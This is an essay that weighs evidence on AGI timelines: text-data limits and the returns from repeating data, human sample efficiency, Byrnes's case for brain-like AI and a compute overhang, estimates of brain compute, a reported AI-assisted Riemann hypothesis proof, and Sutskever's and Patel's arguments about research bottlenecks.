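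The same shortage can also support shorter timelines. A child learns language from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large language model, so a far more efficient way of learning exists, and researchers might find it.

### How much text there is

The Chinchilla proportions come to about 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, the text required therefore grows with the square root of compute:

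tokens = √(20 × compute / 6)

A run with a hundred times more compute therefore needs ten times more text.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that language models would use up the supply of high-quality text by 2024. They put that supply at about 10 trillion tokens. In the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, they raised the figure to about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and moved the median date to 2028. The new estimate combines three numbers:

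- Google's index contains roughly 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of text on each. Allowing for uncertainty, this comes to about 510 trillion tokens.
- Between 10% and 40% of this text, once duplicates are gone, is good enough to train on.
- Developers can use the same text several times, which stretches the supply by up to a factor of five.

Most of the increase came from two discoveries made after the first forecast. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as books and scientific papers, and repeating data during training did less harm than people had thought.

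On the 2024 estimate, developers will probably use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, in a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so 2028 still looks about right for a run that uses the whole stock.

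The text runs out sooner if developers "overtrain", training a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to run. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, it runs out in 2027. Private messages and social media posts could delay the date by about a year and a half, but using them would raise serious privacy and legal problems. Paying people to write more wouldn't help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

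Progress would continue after the text ran out, because developers could keep enlarging the model. In a simple calculation by Villalobos and colleagues, enlarging the model alone adds the equivalent of up to two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before the gains level off.

The shortage is also fairly small for the dates relevant to these forecasts. The training run that would reach Cotra's medium-horizon anchor in early 2031 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations and need about 800 trillion tokens, roughly twice the usable stock projected for 2028. The estimate of that stock is uncertain by much more than a factor of two.

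### Getting more from the same text

Each pass through the training text is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure what extra epochs are worth. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that had seen 178 billion different tokens once. They summarized the results in a formula:

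effective text = unique text × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−extra epochs / 15))]

By this formula, training for four epochs is equivalent to having 3.7 times as much text, 16 epochs is equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and further repetition can never exceed the equivalent of 16 times as much. Since usable compute grows with the square of the text, four epochs allow about 14 times as much compute. A commenter on *The Data Wall is Important* argues from this relationship that public text is enough for training runs costing $100 billion. However, the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition, so applying the gain to it would count repetition twice.

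The formula also overestimates the value of repeated text, because it never counts an extra epoch as harmful. In practice, a model eventually starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that a second epoch is worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. Repeated text falls to half the value of new text, on average, after four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

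Larger models reach the limit after fewer epochs. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Their fitted curves imply that for a fixed amount of text there is a best model size and number of epochs, and that using more compute than this makes the model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, reached a different conclusion about model size. They found that with plenty of compute it is better to keep enlarging the model and cut the number of epochs. On 500 million tokens, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs beat the smaller model trained for seven epochs that the 2023 formula gives for the same compute.

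These limits apply to standard training methods. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much developers could improve models with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They expected this situation to become common because web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for training grows fourfold. When trained on 200 million tokens with the standard method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

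They then made two changes. The first was to strengthen weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training and so discourages memorization. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which is called ensembling. They estimated the lowest loss each method could reach:

| Method | Lowest loss | Text needed by the standard method to match it |
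|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3 times as much |
| Stronger weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.2 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinitely large models and ensembles. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, had the same effect as using 3.75 times as much text. Training it took on the order of 10²⁰ operations, roughly ten thousand times as many as one compute-optimal pass through 200 million tokens. A developer that has just used 5 × 10²⁸ operations to train on all the world's text cannot use ten thousand times as many for its next model.

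Some ways of saving data require much less extra computation. Lovelace and colleagues found that stronger weight decay alone, which adds almost no computation, removed about 70% of the harm from overfitting. The methods are also improving quickly. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that it took a few weeks to get an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens to match a standard model trained on a billion.

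But researchers have tested all this on small amounts of text. Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what developers use for a leading model. They predict that the savings will persist at larger scales, but nobody has published a test at the scale of a leading model.

A weak baseline can also make a new method look more efficient than it is. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, seemed to learn much more from limited text than ordinary models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this advantage in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* with the usual weight decay, but it largely disappeared when they used stronger weight decay for both kinds of model. Hiding words while training an ordinary model still helped, but only as much as having about 1.3 times more text.

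### Learning from 100 million words

Human learning shows that much larger reductions in training data are possible. By about age twelve, a child has encountered roughly 100 million words, or about 125 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. That is 120,000 to 290,000 times as much as the child encountered.

The effect this could have on a forecast depends on how much computation the better method needs. Suppose it needed 100,000 times less text, with the same model size and the same computation per token. Training compute would fall by the same factor, and the forecast date would come almost five years earlier if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. If the method also did 100,000 times more computation on each token, it would still end the shortage of text, but the compute requirement would not change.

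One common objection to the comparison with children is that a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a neural network starts from random numbers. But the genome's three billion base pairs can store at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, while Llama 3's training text contains around 6 × 10¹³, at about four bits per token. So evolution must have supplied something more compact than the missing text, such as a good learning method, useful drives like curiosity, or assumptions about how the world works.

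Such assumptions can greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game, then hid the visual cues that showed which things were objects, ladders or enemies. The time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Removing similar cues from a related game hardly affected a learning program, which had never relied on them.

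Another objection is that children learn from much more than words. The eyes send the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over twelve years of waking life, this adds up to about 15 times the information in a text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, although much of what we see is repetitive. Steven Byrnes replies that people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where sight or hearing is directly relevant. If visual data explained why people need so few words, blind children should need far more. This seems to me a strong argument against the visual explanation, though it doesn't address what evolution contributes.

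The comparison also depends on which skill we measure, and when. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles. But the teenager has already spent some seventeen years learning about roads, objects and other people. A trained language model can also learn quickly, often picking up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. Language models were also better than people at predicting the next word by 2022, so the extra text taught them something that children never learn. Byrnes accepts that the driving comparison is unfair as usually stated, but points out that no known learning algorithm could learn to drive in thirty hours, even after eighteen years of general experience.

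Finally, the brain is very large, with around 150 trillion connections, and larger models need less data to reach a given loss. But size alone can't explain a 100,000-fold gap, because in the Chinchilla formula, enlarging the model does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from having too little data.

These objections narrow the gap but don't close it, so the child is still good evidence that better learning methods exist, but weaker evidence that they would need less compute. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, reached an average score above the human baseline on 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play, though people still did better on 11 of them. It did this by building a model of each game and using it to plan, which takes extra computation for every move. Ensembles also use extra computation to save data.

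Nobody knows how to close the gap, but this suggests AGI is far away only if developers have to close it. A model that needs 100,000 times more text than a child is still useful if the text exists or developers can produce a substitute.

### Better data and substitutes for human text

Counting tokens leaves out how useful each token is. In Epoch AI's account of software progress, Anson Ho suggests that better data may explain most of the recent gains in efficiency. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software had improved tenfold a year, V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, and Ho doubts that the differences between their designs can explain a gain that large.

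He draws on the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that developers have moved from messy web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, chosen for the tasks they want models to do. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Patel and Han's comparison of newer data with newer training recipes supports the same view. Ho is not fully convinced, because some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data still found very fast progress.

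If Ho is right, a shortage of good data would limit the size of training runs and also slow algorithmic progress. Filtering, for example, improves the average quality of the text but leaves less of it. In that case, a forecast that assumes threefold yearly gains from better methods would be too early for both reasons.

Synthetic data avoids this problem if models can write useful new text. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence on training with such text. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can start to produce repetitive, unrealistic text, though mixing in human text helps. The best results came in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers.

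A model can also learn from a stronger one through distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied, with 3% of the training compute. But distillation, like other ways of catching up, cannot help whoever reaches transformative AI first.

In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained a model, without help from a stronger one, to write new documents related to those in a fixed collection, then trained on both sets of documents. This produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times more original text would have produced. The result suggests that ordinary training leaves a good deal of information in the text unused.

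Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the method DeepSeek used for R1, depends even less on new human text. Developers can turn compute into training data by running the model longer. But they need enough suitable problems and a reliable way to check the answers, and it is much harder to check whether a business plan is good than whether a software bug is fixed.

### Whether progress slowed

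The pause in larger training runs in 2025 is not good evidence of a data shortage, though some people thought the shortage had already arrived. GPT-4.5 disappointed many of them despite its enormous training run, and GPT-5 then used less training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less because OpenAI had concentrated on training a smaller model further after its main run. Developers will choose the cheaper way to improve a model whether or not text is scarce.

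Overall progress did not slow. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.55 in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September. The index rose by about 1.2 points a month in both periods. OpenAI's pretraining also began to improve faster in February 2026, when a shortage of text should have been making improvement harder.

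This is good evidence that substitutes worked in 2025 and 2026, at least for the skills that benchmarks measure. Most benchmarks have checkable answers, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The index is weaker evidence about work where success is hard to judge or takes years to become clear. It also covers a period before the projected exhaustion date, so developers could still add human text wherever they had no good substitute.

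Timelines will be longer than a forecast based on compute alone predicts if human-written text runs out before there are substitutes for training every ability that transformative AI needs. Larger models could sustain progress for part of that delay. If the substitutes arrive in time, the shortage doesn't affect timelines. Timelines would be shorter only if a substitute or a new way of learning also reduced the compute required, and many methods that save text use more compute.

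## Brain-like AI: a later discovery that needs less compute

Steven Byrnes thinks researchers will eventually find a way of learning much closer to the brain's, and that it will need far less compute as well as far less data. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes three predictions about it:

- Language models will never reach AGI, so somebody has to discover a different kind of AI first. He says this will take "probably 5 to 25 years", which means between about 2030 and 2050.
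- Once researchers understand the new method, training a human-level AI from scratch will take something like one gaming GPU, the graphics card in a home computer.
- It will then take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to turn a method that looked irrelevant into superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

### Later, cheaper and with less warning

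The need for a discovery is an added requirement, so on its own it can only delay AGI. But Byrnes also removes the requirement that sets the date in Cotra's model, which is enough compute. He guesses that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his figure is about 2 × 10²². Grok 4, the largest known training run in mid-2026, used 25,000 times as much. In the crossing formula, the distance left to cover is minus 4.4 orders of magnitude. If physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, developers would have had enough for the run about eight years before Grok 4. On this view, we can't learn anything about the date of AGI from the trend in compute.

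Byrnes's timelines are short by the standards of 2020 but fairly long by those of 2026. His whole range falls before 2052, Cotra's original median. But at the growth rates measured since her forecast, developers would reach her medium-horizon anchor in early 2031, and nearly all of his range is later than that.

The new method would also give people little time to prepare. Thirty person-years is two years of work for fifteen people, and Byrnes estimates that the method would go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most two years. A single training run might even be enough, perhaps within a week. By comparison, he says that language models in the scenario *AI 2027* make the same progress after millions of person-years of research.

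He expects the hard part of the research to come earlier, while hardly anyone is paying attention. Language models can already do so much that a new method will attract little money until it can do things they can't. He compares such a method to probabilistic programming, which most people ignore even though it wins on a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses.

The figure of one GPU is rough. An RTX 4090, the card Byrnes has in mind, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second, so 2 × 10²² operations would take it seven and a half years. He says in a footnote that training on a single card might take "many months", which would require cutting the number of operations by roughly another factor of ten. He expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips instead. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each, ten H100s would finish in 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he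 predicts. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that many chips, and a chip shortage would hardly delay them.

### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as a mostly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, with 100 million repeating units of about six layers each. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the small human genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, which had no obvious connection to survival on the African savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack.

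This is good evidence that a more general learning method exists, but not that anyone will find it soon. After decades of work and billions of dollars, researchers have dozens of contradictory theories about the layers of the cortex, and only toy simulations based on them. Byrnes mentions this record to show that there is something left to discover, but a skeptic could equally cite it to argue that the discovery is a long way off. The small size of the genome doesn't settle the timing either, because, as one commenter points out, short code can take a very long time to reverse-engineer.

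The short warning needs a separate argument, because a simple method can still improve slowly. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but leaves them little to imitate beyond what people already know. He expects brain-like AI to develop more like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that level took very little more. Developers could also make a brain-like system larger and faster than a brain and copy it as often as they liked. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look through what he calls a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers.

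### Would weaker versions come first?

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that a new paradigm is possible, but not that it would arrive almost finished. He thinks somebody will have an inefficient version before anyone has an efficient one, and will probably run it on a huge cluster and may combine it with language models. He expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

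Greenblatt's first counterexample is language models. A 30-page guide could explain the core of how modern ones work, but developing them still took years of research. He also reads the history of Go differently. In his account, programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill, and people got good results along the way by having them imitate human play.

He uses the training record of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, to estimate how much more compute it takes to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. Ten times more compute raised the program by about two to four standard deviations in the distribution of human players. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5, so closing that gap would take 30 to 300 times more compute. In practice, he expects AI systems near the level of top humans to gain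 only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. If that rate held across the whole gap, closing it would take about 40,000 times more compute.

If Greenblatt is right, the change would be slower but could also start earlier. He imagines a first version that is a thousand times less efficient than the brain. One commenter on the essay puts the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, so this version would need about 3 × 10²⁶, less than Grok 4 used. A company with a cluster that large could use the method before anyone made it efficient.

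Byrnes replied that early versions will exist but won't impress anyone, because a brain-like system missing an essential part would not yet do anything that language models can't. He also doubts that imitation would help. He thinks a woman would learn less if a module in her brain made her repeat whatever she had heard in the same context. He compared language models to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt answered that this comparison favors his own view, because it implies that language models will automate a good deal of human work first and that the new paradigm will need a year or two and vast compute to beat the best humans.

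Another commenter argued that evolution improves a design through small steps that are each useful, so the brain's method may combine something like 20 innovations that all helped on their own. Researchers might find a few of them, build an AGI that is mediocre or extremely expensive, and then need years to find the rest. Somebody else replied that inventors developed the steam engine gradually, but an engineer who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is added. This is a good reply if researchers copy the brain. If they invent the method themselves, they are more likely to go through the weaker versions that Greenblatt expects.

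### How much computing a brain does

Byrnes defends the single GPU in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023). He starts from a report on the brain by Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied two quantities:

operations per second = (signals crossing synapses per second) × (operations per signal)

Carlsmith assumed that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each passing a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The midpoint of this range on a log scale is 10¹⁵, which is Cotra's central estimate.

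Byrnes prefers the low end. He thinks 10¹⁴ is the better count of synapses, and that one operation per signal is enough because a synapse may do little more than simple logic. He would then divide by perhaps another 100, a number he doesn't justify, because a programmer who understood the brain's method would not have to simulate neurons. Similarly, a laptop does far less work to multiply two numbers directly than to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He settles on 10¹⁴ operations per second as a very conservative upper limit, which is close to the speed of an RTX 4090.

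Jacob Cannell, who has studied both neuroscience and GPU programming, estimates the total for a human life. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, puts 30 years of brain activity at 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so we can compare all these estimates:

| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 10²² |
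| Byrnes, upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ |
| Cotra, central | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Cannell | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ | 10²³ to 10²⁵ |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |

Grok 4's training run used more compute than any of these totals, and Grok 4 was not AGI, so a lifetime's worth of compute is not enough with current methods. Byrnes takes this to mean that the right method is missing. Cotra had already allowed for such a shortfall by setting her lifetime anchor at about 10²⁸ operations.

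The single GPU could also run out of memory. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised that limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That is far more than the 16 gigabytes he had assumed the computer would have, but he kept his 75% confidence that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI at human speed. According to Byrnes, Cannell thought that training such an AI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory.

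Metaculus users' estimates were further from Byrnes's. In early 2023, their median estimate of the speed needed to run a human-level AI was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 3,000 times his upper limit. Even at that speed, 30 years of experience would take only about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, less than Grok 4 used.

### Whether the brain is close to the physical limit

Yudkowsky, who rejected biological estimates as a way to predict when AGI will arrive, has also claimed, in a passage that Cannell quotes, that the brain's computation is around half a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit.

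This limit is the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain's 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, but if Yudkowsky is right, the brain performs only about 10¹⁶ operations a second. He attributes this inefficiency to the thousands of ions that a neuron has to pump in and out of each stretch of nerve fiber before it can fire again, and concludes that an AGI could in principle compute far more efficiently than a brain.

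Cannell objects that this compares synapses with simple switches. A synapse multiplies a signal by the strength of the connection and adds the result to a total, which takes orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a bit. The brain also spends energy moving signals around. Taking both into account, he thinks brains are close to the best energy efficiency that conventional hardware can reach. As further evidence, he points out that chipmakers are approaching the limits of miniaturization, yet brains still use less energy.

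Another forum user published a rebuttal of his physics the same month. Byrnes gives an example that favors Yudkowsky's side. A nerve fiber without insulation uses energy along its whole length to carry a signal, without doing any computation.

Cannell still expected AGI soon. He thinks that intelligence is conceptually easy, that researchers had worked out much of it by the 1990s, and that it mostly requires compute. Since a human lifetime takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations, he predicted that AGI would need about as much training compute as GPT-4, which already existed when he wrote. He expected superintelligence to need far more compute. He did not expect AGI to reach it by rewriting its own code, because the brain is already close to efficient, which leaves little room for such improvement.

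He suggests that GPT-4 fell short of AGI partly because a brain also reads and writes 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes of memory in 30 years. A GPU can do 100 to 1,000 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read or write one byte. Matching the top of his range would therefore take a training run of 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations, two to twenty times as large as Grok 4's. If physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, that adds about two years at most.

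So Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what happens after AGI. If brains are near-efficient, the compute in a human lifetime is a reasonable estimate of what AGI needs, and developers already have that much. If brains are wasteful, AGI could need even less. An efficient brain implies long timelines only if engineers can't match it. They might fail to because evolution might have packed the brain with so much fine-tuned machinery that AI will need far more compute to do the same work. Byrnes rejects the premise that engineers can't match the brain, because he thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error.

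The physical limit affects timelines even less, because it concerns energy, which developers have plenty of. A one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains. One commenter told Cannell that even if he is right about efficiency, a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory.

### Chips that are ready for a cheaper method

The overhang argument is that companies have already bought enormous numbers of chips for language models, so a method that needs less compute could use them as soon as someone discovers it. Byrnes estimates that the compute that went into Grok 4 could train 25,000 human-level AIs from scratch. He also expects that there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of these AIs at human speed.

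A later discovery could lead to faster change afterwards because of the overhang of chips that accumulate while researchers are still looking. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the largest run will be about 600 times bigger after five more years of searching. People would have five more years before AGI, but perhaps much less time between the first human-level system and superintelligence.

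How much the overhang speeds up progress depends on how efficient the new method is when it first works. At Greenblatt's slower rate of improvement, going from skilled human to strongly superhuman performance takes about 40,000 times more compute. If the method reaches skilled-human level at 2 × 10²² operations, existing clusters can supply most of that increase immediately. If it needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations to reach that level, on one of the largest clusters, the increase takes about four and a half years, even with effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year. Greenblatt says the supply of compute could be a bottleneck, but less of one if the data centers built for language models were still standing.

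Some people have used the overhang as a reason to build AGI sooner. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff, because there would be less of a compute overhang. Byrnes thinks it is much too late for that, because if one gaming PC from 2023 is enough for AGI, the overhang is already enormous and hurrying would hardly reduce it.

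### How soon to expect the discovery

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* called it "a big sigh of relief" if language models don't lead to AGI, because the commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within the next 5 to 10 years. Neuroscience is an old field, and it has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one.

Somebody replied that experiments on the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become cheap. A run of 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in 2030, so many more groups will be able to test their ideas at that scale. They gave AGI about a 20% chance within a decade if progress with language models stalls. In this argument, unlike in Cotra's model, compute matters because it affects how quickly researchers can find the method.

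This reply fits less well with Byrnes's own figures. At the 2025 price, a run of 2 × 10²² operations cost about $13,000. University groups could have afforded that for years, and none found the method. If a method needs less compute, people have been able to try it for longer, so their failure to find it is stronger evidence that the idea is hard to find.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes expected the objection that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. He answered that valuable ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, can go undiscovered for a long time. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. As of June 2025 nobody had proved it, despite a $1 million prize, and he thought that even a decade of spending by companies might not have produced a proof. He added that many proofs that are elegant in hindsight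 took a lot of work to discover.

In the same essay he predicted that language models would help researchers find the new paradigm only as tools, much as Google does.

Seventeen months later, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had discovered with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the proof itself.

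Byrnes's logical point still holds, since mathematicians' failure to find a proof for 167 years did not show that there was none. But the example no longer supports a long wait, because the problem was solved soon after AI systems became good enough to help. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). If AI can help as much with learning algorithms as it did with number theory, 25 years looks too long for the upper end of Byrnes's range.

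The proof also took an enormous amount of detailed work, as Greenblatt expects of a new paradigm, and doesn't look like a simple idea that everyone had missed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a written version took up more than 250,000 pages. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a mathematician in Quanta Magazine who says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathematicians may still distill it into something short.

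Byrnes's prediction about research tools has held up less well, though people still played a large part in the proof. The same account in Quanta describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which a search engine cannot do.

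Claude had also improved quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but had produced a related result while trying. The paper on that result, Claude (2026), credits the model with the argument and its verification, and a person with posing the problem and guiding the work. OpenAI's models needed even less guidance for the results the company released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

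We can't tell from this whether language models can discover a new kind of AI. Lean can check a proof line by line, but researchers can only test a new learning method by training systems with it, and they have to judge which half-working ideas to pursue. Williams thinks the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, in which case a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof also isn't evidence that a brain-like method would run on one GPU, or that 30 person-years would be enough to finish it.

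Byrnes also said that if language models did discover the new paradigm, he was not sure he would even care, because his concern is what happens after the discovery. His predictions that training will need little compute and that there will be little warning could therefore be right even if he was wrong about language models as research tools. That mistake is more likely to affect his dates. If language models are better researchers than he expected, they could find the new method sooner than people would have, or turn out not to need it.

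## Research ideas as the bottleneck

Like Byrnes, who doubts that language models will ever reach AGI, Ilya Sutskever thinks they lack something essential. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies had plenty of compute but too few ideas about how to use it (*Ilya Sutskever*).

If research ideas are the bottleneck, compute-based forecasts give dates that are too early, because developers will be able to afford the necessary training run before anybody knows what to train. But a shortage of ideas can also lead to an earlier date if AI systems can come up with the ideas themselves.

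### Two arguments for a later date

Sutskever says that researchers tried many different approaches between 2012 and 2020, and that companies mostly scaled up one recipe from about 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, as training a larger network with more data and compute reliably gave a better model. He thinks this period is ending, partly because text is finite and partly because he doubts that a hundred times more compute would transform everything. If physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, companies will have a hundred times more in 3.6 years. He therefore expects much less from the rest of this decade than compute-based forecasts imply.

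Sutskever's main reason is that models generalize much worse than people. He compares a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. He would expect a student who also does well, but after only 100 hours of practice, to have the better career. He also suspects that companies choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on, which would explain why models do better on tests than in ordinary work.

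People learn mathematics and programming quickly too, although evolution had no time to prepare them for either. Sutskever infers that humans have a better way of learning, and he says he has opinions about what it is but can't discuss them. He expects a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. Most of this range is later than early 2031, when the corrected forecast reaches Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

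He doesn't think a lack of compute is holding up the discovery. It was in the 1990s, because researchers with good ideas could only give demonstrations too small to convince anyone. But AlexNet needed only two GPUs, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he equates to about two of today's.

Patel objected that the Transformer became important only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed, but still thought that SSI, which had raised $3 billion, could afford to show that a different approach works. By public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, but Sutskever said that larger companies divide their compute among many more projects.

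Patel (2025) argued in June that models lack continual learning, the ability to get better with practice as an employee does. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, and rated the models at five out of ten on simple language tasks, but their failure to improve bothered him most. In his analogy, a saxophone student has to leave at the first mistake, and the next student reads the teacher's notes on what went wrong and then tries. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, but it is roughly how users have to teach a language model.

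Patel gave two dates at which he would take an even bet:

- 2028 for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices.
- 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models, and he pointed out that even simple ideas take a long time to get working. The method behind o1 amounts to training a model on problems with checkable answers, but OpenAI didn't release o1 until two years after GPT-4.

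Compute also affects Patel's forecast. He thought training compute, which had been growing more than fourfold a year, could not sustain that rate after 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better methods, and the chance of AGI in any given year would drop sharply. So even a forecaster who thinks ideas are the bottleneck may expect them to come faster while compute is growing.

### If AI can find the missing idea

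Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, agreed with most of Patel's essay but expected continual learning by the end of 2028. In a comment on the essay, he predicted that AI would be better than any human programmer by early 2028, that research on algorithms would then speed up, and that ideas that had seemed likely to come in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. His argument applies the feedback in Davidson's 2023 model to a single discovery.

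Kokotajlo's dates imply that research would have to go about five times as fast. If human researchers would have found the idea in 2032, a little over four years of their work would remain in early 2028, and all of it would have to be done by the end of 2028.

AI would have to do this research without continual learning, the ability the research is meant to produce. A model that forgets what it learned yesterday may be a poor researcher, just as such models were poor assistants for Patel's podcast. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the same essay, however, expects AI to automate AI research before it can learn as efficiently as the best humans. He thinks models can compensate with much more data and compute, and with practice tasks they build themselves. On this view, AI research could speed up without continual learning, though continual learning would still be useful.

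It is also unclear how much a very large number of AI researchers would add. When Patel asked Sutskever about a million copies of him working in a data center, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently. He said language models from different companies are so alike because they train on nearly the same text.

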